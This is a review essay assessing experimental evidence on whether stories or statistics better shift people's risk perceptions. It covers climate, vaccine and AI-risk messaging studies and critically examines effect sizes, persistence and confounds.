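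Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that they attract an audience. Participants in several experiments enjoyed the story more than the equivalent factual message. However, none of the experiments comparing the two let people choose whether to watch, so they don't show how much larger the story's audience would have been. This limitation matters for experts because they can ignore a warning, and a specialist short of time might well choose a two-page argument over a film.

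### How long the effects last

Rahmani and colleagues found that stories still had an effect after a delay. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, stories had an average effect of 0.27 immediately and 0.20 between one week and two years later. The difference was not significant, but the two averages come largely from different experiments, and online studies almost never followed people up. In nearly all the experiments that tested people both soon afterwards and much later, the effect shrank.

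Oschatz and Marker tested whether stories keep their lead over other messages. The overall lead was 0.14 immediately after exposure and 0.16 at follow-up, which took place between one and 180 days later, with an average of 62 days. At follow-up, it was 0.19 for attitudes, 0.13 for intentions and 0.15 for behaviour. The lead for beliefs was 0.11, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.34, so chance could explain it.

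The researchers concluded that the lead persists, but one of their own results casts doubt on this. They related the size of the lead to the length of the delay in days and got a coefficient of −0.002, which they described as close to zero. At that rate, the lead would shrink by about 0.12 over two months, which is most of the lead. An estimate from 14 studies is shaky, and the studies with long delays may have differed in other ways. Still, the evidence that stories keep their lead for months is weaker than the simple before-and-after comparison suggests.

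The most striking evidence that stories affect beliefs for longer than statistics do comes from a single set of experiments. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) found that the average effect of statistics on beliefs faded by 73% in one day, while the effect of stories faded by 32%. Their 2022 working paper of the same title describes the main experiment, in which 985 people recruited online guessed the probability that a randomly chosen review of an invented product was positive. More accurate guesses gave them a better chance of winning $30.

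Each participant considered three products. They knew that every possible share of positive reviews was equally likely, so a sensible starting guess was 50%. They then saw a statistic about one product, such as "4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive." They saw a single review of another product with a story attached, such as a customer's account of stale sushi and a rude waiter. They learned nothing more about the third. They guessed each product's share of positive reviews immediately and again the next day, and the researchers had told them in advance that the information would matter for both guesses.

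At first, statistics from a sample of reviews moved people's guesses by 20.6 percentage points in the direction of the evidence, and stories about one customer's experience moved them by 18.3. Both shifts were close to what Bayes' rule implies if one counts only the rating in the story. A day later, the effect of statistics had fallen to 5.6 points and that of stories to 12.3, more than twice as large.

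Forgetting caused the gap between stories and statistics. On the second day, 61% of participants correctly recalled that they had seen a story and whether it was positive or negative, but only 27% could do the same for the statistic. Just 7% remembered the exact numbers. Among those who recalled the type and direction of the evidence, the effects of stories and statistics had faded almost equally. The gap also widened as the number of products rose from one to three to six, which suggests that people were mixing up similar pieces of information. Statistics about different products are easy to confuse, but a story includes distinctive details, such as a restaurant's stale sushi, that tie it to one product.

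This gap should usually be smaller for experts. A grid engineer who reads a failure rate can relate it to what they already know and look it up again. The researchers excluded participants who admitted writing the information down, as a professional would normally do with an important number. But an expert who hears twenty risk estimates at a one-day conference is in much the same position as someone trying to remember six products.

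A communicator can also make a statistic more memorable without replacing it with a story. In another experiment, Graeber and colleagues asked people to imagine a typical review when they saw the statistic. This didn't change their first guesses, but the statistic had more influence the next day. Pairing a failure rate with one concrete example of a failure might have a similar effect on readers of a technical report.

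Stories can even keep influencing people who know they should ignore them. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, showed 1,500 online participants an analyst's recommendation about each of four invented companies. Two of the recommendations included a story. Every participant then learned that one recommendation of each kind was really about a different company and therefore irrelevant. The irrelevant recommendation with a story still moved their estimates by 4.2 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 1 point for the one without.

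In a follow-up experiment, people who knew from the start that the information was irrelevant were still influenced more when it included a story. The extra influence disappeared when the researchers used neutral descriptions instead of stories that praised or criticised the company. In another experiment, participants were more confident in their estimates after an irrelevant story than after an irrelevant recommendation (41.6 against 37.6 out of 100). A warning story that turns out to be wrong could therefore leave some people more worried than the remaining evidence justifies. However, these effects are small, and the participants knew nothing else about the companies.

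### How far to trust the averages

Meta-analyses can exaggerate an effect if journals favor striking results. A common sign of this *publication bias* is that small studies report larger effects than big ones, since a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. Rahmani and colleagues found no such pattern in their 377 findings, and they had also searched for unpublished dissertations. Oschatz and Marker found no clear sign of bias either, but a test on 14 studies can easily miss a moderate bias.

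A coding decision may have inflated Rahmani and colleagues' main results. When it was unclear which way a story should change people's answers, they recorded the size of the effect and ignored its direction. Random differences then count as positive effects, which raises the average. This problem affects the comparison of stories with no message, but in the comparison with non-story messages, they counted results that favoured the non-story message as negative.

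Stories may also have smaller effects outside the laboratory. Rahmani and colleagues found that stories had an average effect of 0.32 in laboratory experiments but only 0.11 in field experiments, compared with no message or an unrelated one. The field result could be due to chance. Oschatz and Marker found that the lead of stories at follow-up was also smaller in the field, at 0.11 compared with 0.36 in the laboratory. Shen and colleagues found a larger lead in the field, but most of their field studies used video and stories tailored to the audience.

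A harder problem is that the competing messages often differed in facts as well as form. Rahmani and colleagues limited their second analysis to experiments whose messages gave equivalent information, which makes it the most relevant to the effect of form, but only 14 experiments qualified. Individual trials with closely matched texts, such as those on vaccination, are better suited to separating form from content.

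The topics are also far from technological risk. All of Shen and colleagues' studies were about health, as were all but two of Oschatz and Marker's. Most of Rahmani and colleagues' were about health or prejudice, and stories appeared to have a larger effect on prejudice than on other subjects. A drama can reduce prejudice by making a character sympathetic, but that gives an engineer no obvious reason to think a grid failure more likely. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) covers a closer subject.

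Finally, the pooled experiments included almost no experts. About half of the comparisons in Shen and colleagues' analysis, and half of the studies in Oschatz and Marker's, used students. Both analyses found similar results for students and other participants, so using students may not distort the results for the general public much. But neither team sorted participants by professional training, and the non-students were mostly people learning about their own health. A doctor reading the same messages would already know most of the facts and could judge whether the patient in the story was typical.

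## Experiments on climate change

Most people learn about the future harms of climate change from specialists, as they do with rare technical dangers, but many more persuasion experiments have studied climate change. Choi and colleagues pooled studies of environmental messages and found that stories significantly increased people's sense of risk and their intention to act. Statistics affected attitudes less consistently, and their effect was stronger when they described the local area. Stories increased the sense of risk more when they were told on video, and longer messages influenced behaviour more than shorter ones.

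Statistics also raised both intentions and the sense of risk when the message was explicit, so a plainly stated case can have some of the same effects as a story. The Erfurt vaccine experiment showed that a stronger sense of risk does not always come with a higher estimate of probability.

### A fisherman on the radio

In *Personal Stories Can Change Climate Change Beliefs and Attitudes*, Gustafson, Ballew and colleagues tested a real 90-second radio item in which Richard Mode, an older sportsman from North Carolina, describes his sadness at what climate change has done to the places where he hunts and fishes. In the first experiment, 362 American conservatives answered ten questions about global warming, then either heard the item or sorted words. After a distracting question about a Star Wars film, they answered the ten questions again.

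On all ten questions combined, listeners ended up 0.12 standard deviations more convinced and concerned than the control group. The researchers call their effects small to medium, but they measured them against only the variation left after adjusting for each person's earlier answers. An effect of 0.12 is small when compared with the ordinary spread of answers, as *d* does.

The answers to individual questions are more informative. The story had its largest effect on beliefs about its own subject, recreational fishing. Listeners rated the harm to fishing at 4.22 out of 7, compared with 3.78 in the control group. They were also somewhat surer that global warming is happening (4.62 against 4.37), but the two groups rated harm to future generations almost identically (4.42 and 4.38). A story about a ship losing its position in fog might likewise make readers worry about ports without making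 them think an attack on satellites much more probable.

The second experiment had a better control group, which heard a radio item of the same length about the speed of cheetahs. The researchers recruited 581 moderates and conservatives from six southeastern states. This time the overall effect was 0.21, and people who heard the story differed from the control group on every question, including whether humans cause global warming. Feelings of worry and compassion statistically accounted for the effect on most individual questions. This is limited evidence that the emotions caused the effect, because the researchers did not vary them separately, and people already convinced by the story might have reported more worry as a result.

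Both experiments measured beliefs in the same session. Neither included a factual item, such as one about falling fish stocks, which might have worked just as well. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of ways to counter misinformation, describes the same gap in research on corrections, where studies that favour stories often compare them with no correction.

### Stories against facts

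*Stories vs. facts* (Morris, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) compared a story with a factual version. In the first study, 158 people at a Danish university read an environmental story, an informational text with the same content and number of words, or a neutral article about the construction of a university. Story readers had twice the odds of subscribing to a Greenpeace newsletter as readers of the informational text, and 1.95 times the odds of recycling. They also donated more of their payment (*d* = 0.21), but the confidence interval was wide (−0.18 to 0.59) because each group had only about 53 people. Six weeks later, story readers were more likely to answer an unpaid follow-up survey, which suggests goodwill but doesn't show that any belief had lasted.

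Morris and colleagues conclude that stories consistently did better than facts at encouraging action, but their other two studies give little support for this. In one, 315 Americans each watched four real climate videos that were either story-like or factual. The story-like videos absorbed viewers much more (*d* = 0.64) but did not lead them to volunteer more time for climate research. In the other, 81 people watched six videos and could donate up to a dollar after each one. Story structure had no direct effect on donations. The researchers report a very small indirect effect (*d* = 0.02), in which stories with unhappy endings slowed viewers' hearts and a slower heart went with larger donations.

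Those outcomes were all actions. The most useful comparison for people's sense of risk comes from van Eck and van der Meer's *Narratives of hope and concern?* (2025). They showed 882 American adults a blog post by an invented climate scientist, Professor Wilson, and varied one paragraph. Wilson either describes a heat wave that closed his children's school or gives government figures, such as the rise in US heat waves from two a year in the 1960s to about six now.

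Perceived risk averaged 4.83 out of 7 after the story and 4.78 after the figures. The difference is a *d* of about 0.03 (95% confidence interval about −0.10 to 0.16), so a single paragraph of story had at most a small advantage over a paragraph of facts. The researchers acknowledge that a longer story might have absorbed readers more. Every group read a climate message, so the two versions could have raised perceived risk equally, or neither could have raised it.

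Readers found Wilson equally credible in both versions (4.97 out of 7). Unlike the acquaintance in Clark and colleagues' banking experiments, he did not lose credibility by telling a story, perhaps because his title had already convinced readers that he was competent. The more effective tone depended on the format, though. When Wilson told his personal story, readers found him more credible if he sounded optimistic than if he sounded neutral (5.18 against 4.70). When he gave figures, they were more willing to act if he sounded neutral than if he sounded optimistic (4.24 against 3.77).

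Pessimism made the post more emotionally intense to read but did not raise perceived risk. This is some evidence against the idea that the fisherman's story worked only by making people worry.

Banerjee and Momsen (2025) found that facts presented in an unscientific style, without being turned into stories, changed beliefs more than facts presented in a scientific style, although neither significantly changed behaviour. Some of the effect that communicators attribute to stories may therefore come from ordinary language.

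### Climate fiction after a month

Short stories by professional writers are a stronger test of narrative than a paragraph in a blog post. In *Environmental Literature as Persuasion*, Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues (2020) ran what they describe as the first experiment on both the immediate and the delayed effects of climate fiction. They randomly assigned people to read one of two very different climate stories or, as a control, a story by David Foster Wallace. One of the climate stories was "The Tamarisk Hunter", a speculative story set in a dystopia, according to Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test*.

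In Lit Hub's *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, Schneider-Mayerson reports that both stories had similar, small to medium effects. Readers became more concerned that climate change would harm them and future generations. They also expected it to cause more droughts, poverty and refugees, so the stories changed feelings and some beliefs about consequences.

When the researchers tested the same people a month later, the effects had shrunk and were no longer statistically significant, though some effect may have remained. Schneider-Mayerson warns against concluding that all climate fiction has only passing effects, and this experiment tested only two short stories. It shows that an absorbing story can change minds on the day yet leave little detectable effect four weeks later. Nobody in the experiment read a factual article, so it can't show whether the effects of facts would have faded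 faster, as those of statistics did in Graeber and colleagues' experiments.

### A film about a sudden ice age

The 2004 disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* is closer to the problem of rare technical risks than most climate messages are. In it, global warming shuts down an ocean circulation in the North Atlantic and causes a new ice age. Climate scientists at the time considered a shutdown possible but unlikely, with a high impact if it happened. They thought it would be much slower than in the film.

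*Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) reports two nationally representative surveys of Americans, one a week before the film's release and one four weeks later. The second included extra people who had seen the film, to compare with non-viewers. Anthony Leiserowitz, who led the research, gives the main results in an essay also called *The Day After Tomorrow*. Among viewers, 83% were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more likely to think that warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or cause an ice age.

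Leiserowitz concludes that the film changed people's views, but the viewers had chosen to buy tickets, and people already concerned about the climate may have been more eager to go. If 73% of Americans were concerned beforehand, and 11% of the concerned and 6% of the unconcerned saw the film, then 83% of viewers and 72% of non-viewers would be concerned without the film changing anyone's mind. Leiserowitz found that the differences remained after he adjusted for demographic and political factors, which makes this explanation less likely. But people of the same age, education and party can still differ in their interest in the climate. Random assignment deals with such unmeasured differences because only chance decides who sees the film.

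The same problem affects any comparison of people who did and did not choose to watch *Don't Look Up*, the 2021 satire in which a comet represents climate change.

Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, avoided the problem by giving the same 300 filmgoers at a cinema in Norwich nearly identical questionnaires just before and just after the film. Afterwards they were significantly more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks, and many felt strongly motivated to act. But they thought extreme events caused by climate change were *less* likely than they had before. Viewers also had trouble telling the science from the fiction.

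This design has its own weakness, since no control group answered the questions twice without seeing the film. The pattern is still a warning for anyone planning to dramatise a technical danger. Perhaps viewers saw an ice age arrive impossibly fast and became more sceptical of the real possibility behind it. If so, experts might react more strongly, because they would spot more of the errors. A scenario could then make its audience more anxious about a subject but less inclined to believe the specific claim its makers cared about.

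The film's reach may have mattered more than its effect on each viewer. Leiserowitz puts its audience at about 10% of the US population, so even if it caused the whole 11-point difference, it raised national concern by only about one point. But it did draw attention to the subject, and traffic to climate websites was higher from ten days before the release until nineteen days after it. Since the increase began before the film opened, publicity must account for part of it.

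### Eleven messages in 63 countries

Separate experiments are hard to compare because they use different people and questions. A tournament tests many messages at once on the same outcomes. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest tournament on climate change. The researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven messages or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

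None of the eleven was a ready-made story, but some asked people to imagine events or write about them:

- The "psychological distance" exercise described two recent disasters in the participant's region, then asked people to write about how climate change would affect their own family and community, as if it were happening today.
- The letter exercise asked people to write to a child who would read the letter as an adult in 2055, describing what they had done to protect the planet.
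- The scientific consensus message stated that 99% of expert climate scientists agree that the Earth is warming, mainly because of human activity, and showed this in a pie chart.
- The negative emotion message presented alarming facts and pictures about what climate change could do.

Belief in climate change, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, rose most after the distance exercise, by 2.3 points. Support for climate policies rose most after the letter exercise, by 2.6 points. The alarming facts most increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media, which was 12.1% higher than in the control group. The distance exercise, which combined facts with imagination, raised belief more than the bare statement of consensus did, but the difference was small, since the exercise itself raised belief by only 2.3 points.

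The tournament can't isolate the effect of telling a story. The distance exercise gave people more facts than the pie chart did, took longer and made them write something, any of which could explain its lead. Average belief started at 85.7, which left little room for it to rise. Several messages had larger effects on people who were initially unsure. Policy support was harder to change among sceptics, and the alarming facts appeared to reduce it.

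To measure action, the researchers let participants earn up to eight real trees by searching pages of numbers for particular combinations. None of the messages increased the number of trees. The distance exercise, the letter exercise and the alarming facts all appeared to reduce it, although each had worked best on another outcome, possibly in part because the longest messages used up people's patience. After the researchers adjusted for time, five messages, including the one on scientific consensus, had positive effects, but the distance and letter exercises still did not. Willingness to search for numbers at the end of an online survey is also a poor guide to whether an official would fund a backup system.

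*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* describes a later tournament that focused on action. In it, telling people their carbon footprint, which environmental agencies widely recommend, did not change their behaviour. Professional judgement about messages is not very reliable either. In a forecasting study linked to the 63-country tournament, academics predicted the messages' effects on Americans' beliefs and policy support better than the public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting.

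### From climate change to rarer dangers

These experiments tested the public, so they offer no direct evidence about experts in any field. Van Eck and van der Meer recommend repeating their work with scientists, partly because scientists may fear their colleagues' judgement more than the public's. Climate change also differs from rare technical risks in ways that affect which results might carry over.

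Richard Mode could describe climate changes that had already happened, and a sceptical listener could check them against a long record of measurements. Satellite navigation has never failed worldwide, so a communicator has to invent a story of such a failure or use a smaller incident. The climate fiction and disaster film studies are therefore better guides for communicating this kind of risk than the radio experiments. They are also less encouraging, because one effect faded within a month and one probability estimate fell.

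Communicators on climate can also cite a consensus. The pie chart in the tournament took one sentence to explain and needed no story, but many rare risks have no agreed figure to chart. Parts of climate science also lack one. Lowe and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to collect expert estimates of abrupt climate change, in which several experts declined to answer because they thought the science too uncertain. Where specialists disagree this much, communicators have to defend their estimates step by step, and none of the climate experiments tested an argument of that kind.

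Politics further complicates the comparison. Gustafson and colleagues chose conservatives and moderates, and suggest that southern listeners may have seen the fisherman as similar to themselves or as sharing their values. A story that overcomes political resistance is less likely to persuade grid engineers whose doubts are technical. They need answers to their objections, which a conversation can provide but a fixed text cannot. Researchers have begun testing chatbot conversations with climate sceptics.

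The scales would need to change too. Most people in the tournament already believed in climate change, so their answers clustered near the top of the scale, whereas estimates of rare risks cluster near the bottom. If a message raised an engineer's estimate from 1% to 2%, the expected harm would double, even though the one-point change is less than half the change in belief produced by the tournament's winning message.

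## Experiments on vaccines and pandemics

Serious reactions to vaccines are a rare harm caused by a technology, but unlike a worldwide loss of satellite navigation, they have happened often enough to be counted. *Persuasiveness of Statistics and Patients' and Mothers' Narratives in Human Papillomavirus Vaccine* (Okuhara, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2018) gives the rate of severe reactions to the vaccine against cervical cancer as one in 4.3 million. Knowing the rate lets researchers test whether a story shifts people's judgement away from it.

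The best-known experiments used invented vaccines said to harm between 5% and 40% of the people who took them. They show how stories influence people who have also been told the probability of harm, but not how people respond when that probability is tiny.

### Ten accounts against one percentage

Betsch, Ulshöfer and colleagues (2011), in *The Influence of Narrative v. Statistical Information on Perceiving Vaccination Risks*, first told participants how often a vaccine caused adverse events. Participants then read ten personal accounts on a simulated online message board. In the first experiment, one, two or four of the ten reported an adverse event. Participants who read more of these reports thought the vaccine was riskier and had less intention of getting it. The change in perceived risk statistically accounted for the change in intention. According to *Risks and Benefits of Web-Based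 Patient Narratives*, a systematic review, the number of adverse-event reports explained 12% of the variation in perceived risk, in a sample of only about 60 people.

The second experiment compared the influence of the two kinds of evidence. The statistic was either 20% or 40%, and either two or four of the ten accounts reported harm. The number of accounts reporting harm had more influence than the statistic. Emotional accounts raised perceived risk more than unemotional ones, but richer accounts had no more effect than sparse ones.

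To see why this is a mistake, suppose the 20% came from 1,000 vaccinated people, of whom 200 had a reaction. Adding ten more people would leave the rate at 20.0% if two of them had a reaction, and raise it to 20.2% if four did. So two extra bad accounts should raise an estimate by about 0.2 percentage points, while changing the statistic from 20% to 40% should raise it by about 20. Even 0.2 points is too large an increase, because people who had a bad reaction are probably more likely to post about it.

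The participants' responses are partly defensible, because "risk" can mean how bad a harm is as well as how likely it is, and a personal account gives some information about how bad it is. Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for designers of patient decision aids, report that the accounts in this study lowered the perceived chance of adverse events and raised their perceived severity. That fits the later Erfurt experiment, in which message-board posts changed students' sense of risk much more than their percentage estimates.

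The severity defence does not cover every case. Trevena and colleagues also describe an experiment on treatments for heart disease in which 58% of people who read no patients' stories chose bypass surgery, the more effective but more invasive option, compared with 37% of people who read stories whose mix of outcomes matched the treatments' success rates. The stories put many people off surgery even though they gave no new information about how often it worked.

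### What readers take from a set of stories

Betsch and colleagues followed up the Erfurt experiment with a study of 464 people recruited online. All of them learned that 20% of vaccinated people had adverse events. They then read ten or twenty posts, of which 10%, 20% or 40% reported an adverse event. The share of such posts again affected participants' sense of risk (a standardised coefficient of .38), but its effect on their percentage estimates was not statistically significant (.10). Eight reports in twenty posts had no more effect than four in ten, so readers apparently responded to the rough proportion of reports and not just their number.

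The researchers also considered whether people used the posts because they assumed an experimenter would not show them anything irrelevant. They let some participants skip the posts and found no evidence that this assumption alone produced the effect.

*Mistrust of the medical profession and higher disgust sensitivity* describes a similar experiment with 265 students, some of whom learned that the website hosting the stories had an anti-vaccination agenda. More reports of harm raised perceived risk whether the site was partisan or neutral, and regardless of how credible the statistics were.

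Showing a statistic as a picture may sometimes reduce the influence of anecdotes. Trevena and colleagues cite a study in which anecdotes no longer had a significant effect on treatment choices once people had seen a pictograph, a grid of icons showing how many patients out of the total a treatment helps. But the Erfurt students had seen a pictograph of 100 icons, and the posts still influenced their sense of risk.

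None of these experiments compared a story with a plain version of the same facts. A reader who sees four accounts of bad outcomes instead of one has read about more harm, and a list of ten one-line case reports might have had the same effect. The experiments show that people give a few cases too much weight relative to data from a large sample, but not that telling the cases as stories causes this.

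### The same facts in both forms

Vandeberg and colleagues wrote matched texts on childhood vaccination, which are a better test of form. In their first experiment, the texts argued either for or against vaccination, and readers judged how likely and how serious both the vaccine side effects and the diseases were.

The position a text argued had a large effect on perceived risk. On a seven-point scale, people who had read an anti-vaccine text rated the risk of side effects at 3.19, compared with 2.31 for those who had read a pro-vaccine text (*d* of about 0.8). They also rated the risk of disease lower, and that difference was about as large. The difference between narrative and expository versions had a *d* of about 0.13 for the risk of side effects and less than 0.10 for the risk of disease, and both could easily be due to chance.

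Readers of the narratives were considerably more absorbed than readers of the expository texts (5.54 against 4.81 out of 7, a *d* of about 0.7), but they were no more worried. The stories' failure to cause more worry was therefore not due to poor writing.

Stories did seem to have an advantage at first, because people resisted the anti-vaccine text less when it was a narrative (4.31 against 4.86) and were less certain of their own views afterwards. The researchers had not predicted this, so they preregistered a second experiment to check it, with only the anti-vaccine texts and more people who had doubts about vaccines. The gap in resistance shrank from 0.55 to 0.18, small enough to be due to chance, and the format affected neither attitudes nor certainty. Hesitant readers were no more susceptible to the story than confident ones.

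Vandeberg and colleagues suggest reasons why their results differ from those of the message-board experiments. Their readers already knew about measles and had opinions on vaccines, whereas the message-board experiments used an invented disease. Their readers also saw one story rather than ten or twenty. Both explanations are plausible, but the results may not conflict. In both sets of experiments, people thought the risk was greater when they read about more harm or when the text emphasized the harm more. Only Vandeberg and colleagues kept the amount of harm and the emphasis on it constant while changing the form, and the effect of form was then too small to detect.

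### Real news during a measles outbreak

Television reports are closer to how most people come across vaccine stories. For *The effects of scientific messages and narratives about vaccination* (2021), Kuru, Stecula and colleagues edited real news items from the 2019 measles outbreak in the United States and showed them to 2,345 adults from a nationally representative panel. In one item, a mother regretted vaccinating her first child, whose side effects appeared on screen, and said she would not vaccinate her second. In another, Anthony Fauci, then director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, gave statistics on how contagious measles is and how safe the vaccine is. A third was about families whose children had caught measles or could not be vaccinated. The control group watched an item about aspirin.

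The expert's statistics lowered average perceived vaccine risk by 0.17 on a scale from 1 to 4.25. The hesitant mother's story raised it by 0.02 and the families' stories lowered it by 0.02, but neither change differed meaningfully from zero. The expert's statistics also increased support for vaccination policies and willingness to encourage other parents to vaccinate. The mother's story had one small effect, which was to reduce support for those policies.

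The mother's story may have done more harm when paired with the expert, by weakening the expert's effect. When the story came just before the expert, perceived risk was only about 0.08 below the control group, roughly half the expert's effect alone. The experiment could not establish that this weakening was real, and Kuru and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. If it is real, it would matter to anyone arguing about a technical risk in public, since news programmes often pair an anxious individual with a calm specialist.

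The expert's lead over the families is poor evidence that statistics persuade better than stories. Fauci was a well-known authority, and he spoke directly about whether the vaccine was safe, the subject of the questions, while the families talked mainly about the danger of measles. Kuru and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the statistics from the effect of Fauci himself. The experiment does show that a real, professionally made story about a frightening side effect can leave a national audience's beliefs almost unchanged.

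### Adding a story to the statistics

The effect of a single news item may not predict the effect of months of coverage. In Japan, 70 to 80% of eligible girls received the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which protects against cervical cancer, in 2011 and 2012. Then the media ran a series of reports about girls who had allegedly lost the ability to walk or remember things because of the vaccine. In June 2013 the health ministry stopped actively recommending it, and by 2014 only a few percent of girls were getting it. The ministry's decision surely contributed to the collapse, so the stories were not the only cause, but the ministry was reacting to unconfirmed media reports.

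Okuhara and colleagues tested whether a story could help reverse this. They recruited 1,432 mothers whose daughters, aged 12 to 16, had not had the vaccine. One group read statistics about cervical cancer and the vaccine. Two other groups read the same statistics and then a story of cancer, hysterectomy and the fear of recurrence, told by the patient in one group and by her mother in the other. The two stories differed only in using "I" or "my daughter".

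| Group | Intention before (1 to 6) | Intention after | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics only | 2.56 | 2.81 | 0.25 |
| Statistics and patient's story | 2.53 | 2.85 | 0.32 |
| Statistics and mother's story | 2.41 | 2.77 | 0.35 |

After adjustment for the mothers' earlier answers, the group that read the mother's story scored 0.08 points higher than the group that read only statistics. The difference was barely statistically significant and small (*d* of about 0.08). The patient's story made no significant difference. Even the small gain may not be due to the story form, because the mothers who read the mother's story had about 50% more text to read, and all the extra text was about how bad cervical cancer is. No group read a story alone, so the trial shows the effect of adding a story to statistics but not whether a story could replace them.

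All three groups were still, on average, unlikely to vaccinate their daughters. A separate group that read nothing scored 2.30, about half a point below the others, but these mothers answered only once and may have been less willing to begin with. The average changes in the table are a more reliable measure of the messages' effects.

### COVID-19 and influenza

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could test messages about a danger everyone faced. *Tailoring interventions to suit self-reported format preference does not decrease vaccine hesitancy* (Mäki, Karlsson and colleagues, 2023) reports two trials run in Finland in October 2021, one on COVID-19 vaccines with 559 adults and one on influenza vaccines with 540. The trials included only people who put their chance of getting the vaccine below 80%. Participants read three short texts containing statistics from the national health institute,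 three based on real anecdotes, or three about an invented music school.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the intention to get a third COVID-19 dose rose by 1.7 points after the statistics, 1.1 after the anecdotes and 1.3 after the control texts about the music school. The intention to get an influenza vaccine rose by 6.0, 5.6 and 3.5 points, respectively. None of the differences from the control group was significant. The perceived threat of COVID-19 barely changed in either vaccine group.

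Contrary to what Mäki and colleagues had expected, the anecdotes didn't work on people who say they prefer anecdotes when making health decisions. The more people preferred anecdotes, the more frustrating they found the anecdotal texts, and the less relevant and helpful they found both the anecdotal and the statistical texts. For both vaccines, readers rated the statistics more relevant and helpful than the anecdotes.

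About a quarter of the people who read either kind of COVID-19 message said it had made them less willing to get vaccinated. Their answers before and after reading suggest that the messages did not backfire, since average intentions did not fall compared with the control group. But two-thirds of the sample had started below 20 on the scale, so a fall would have been hard to detect.

Mäki and colleagues also summarise an earlier trial with unvaccinated people that did find differences between formats. Plain texts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention raised confidence in COVID-19 vaccines more than stories did. For intentions to get vaccinated, the plain texts did as well as stories about someone who had changed their mind about vaccination, and better than other stories. This suggests that the plot matters. A character who starts out doubtful and gives reasons for changing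 their mind is partly presenting an argument.

These trials did not test beliefs about whether a pandemic will happen. Participants in late 2021 did not need to imagine COVID-19, and most had probably already heard the statistics and many of the anecdotes. Someone warning about a future engineered virus faces an audience that knows less and has fewer fixed opinions. In that respect, the audience is more like the participants who read about an invented disease.

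### How much of the advantage is form

Stories did help in some vaccine trials. Vandeberg and colleagues cite one in which personal accounts promoting adult vaccination raised perceived risk and intentions to get vaccinated more than statistics did. In another, stories and statistics together worked better than either alone. They also cite work by Brendan Nyhan's team in which a story meant to correct misinformation backfired.

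A patient's story may be more persuasive than a percentage only because it also describes the symptoms, the treatment and the months of recovery, which an expository text can do too. Vandeberg and colleagues detected no advantage for their matched narrative. *Explaining seasonality increases perceived effectiveness of influenza vaccination* reports no difference in perceived risk or intention between an expository text and a narrative analogy.

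These results don't rule out a small difference between stories and plain argument. Vandeberg and colleagues' first experiment, for example, could have missed a difference of 0.2 or even 0.3 standard deviations in the perceived risk of side effects. But the results give no reason to expect that rewriting a complete, concrete argument as a story would make people think a danger much more likely. Someone whose argument consists of one number would probably gain more by describing what the harm would be like, whether or not they do so in a story.

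### Raising and lowering perceived risk

People who warn of a danger want stories to raise its perceived risk, while people who promote vaccines often want stories to lower the perceived risk of vaccination. The Erfurt experiment allows a comparison of the two effects because some students read more reports of harm than the statistic implied and others read fewer. The posts moved percentage estimates about equally in both directions, but the students' sense of risk seemed to rise more after alarming posts than it fell after reassuring ones.

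Betsch and colleagues call this a strong negativity bias, but their regression gives it weaker support. Only 94 students, spread over four groups, rated their sense of risk first, and the difference between the upward and downward effects could be due to chance (*p* = .14). While developing their questionnaire, Mäki and colleagues found some independent support for the bias, as negative anecdotes about vaccines for made-up diseases had stronger and more consistent effects than positive ones. But in the measles experiment, neither the alarming story nor the reassuring ones changed perceived risk much.

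If the asymmetry is real, it helps someone who wants to make an audience uneasy about a danger, but not someone who wants the audience to give a higher probability estimate. Most true stories about a rare technical risk are reassuring, because on most days nothing fails. An engineer who has heard dozens of colleagues describe uneventful years may underestimate the risk for the same reason that readers of a bad message board overestimate it.

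Skill with numbers offers some protection. In the Erfurt experiment, the posts affected percentage estimates only among students who rated themselves as less good with numbers, but they influenced the sense of risk among all students, however numerate they said they were. In the follow-up, which used an actual maths test, more numerate people's sense of risk was perhaps slightly less affected, but the result was borderline. A numerate specialist might therefore finish an alarming story with the same percentage in mind and a stronger feeling that something should be done, but this would need testing in trials with doctors or other professionals.

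## Experiments on AI and other technical risks with the public

Advanced AI has never caused a catastrophe, so researchers can't tell participants how often the harm occurs, as they can when they test vaccine messages. Most experiments on AI messages therefore measure participants' concern or policy views, and few measure their probability estimates. The dangers covered range from biased facial recognition, which already harms people, to *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. The participants were members of the public, and most took part online.

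### One victim or many

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. Her team wrote short stories about dangers such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the use of AI to design chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that gave statistics on the scope of the problem. The researchers asked 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia how concerned they were about AI risks, showed each person one story, and then asked again.

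Concern rose after both versions but ended up 0.06 points higher among people who had read about an individual. This difference was statistically significant (*p* = .016), but in a sample this large, that *p*-value implies a difference of at most about 0.11 standard deviations.

Ward and colleagues concluded that vividness fully explained the difference. Participants rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, and the researchers then used a *mediation analysis*, which divides an effect into the part that passes through a measured variable and the part that does not. About 0.04 of the 0.06 points passed through vividness, and the remaining 0.02 could have been due to chance. Readers' sense of control over the risk played almost no role.

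That conclusion is too strong. The researchers randomly assigned the type of victim but not how vivid the story seemed. Someone upset for another reason, such as sympathy for the victim, might have called the story vivid as a result. The unexplained 0.02 is also a third of the total, and the experiment was too small to show that it is zero. Even if vividness was the cause, an argument can be vivid too.

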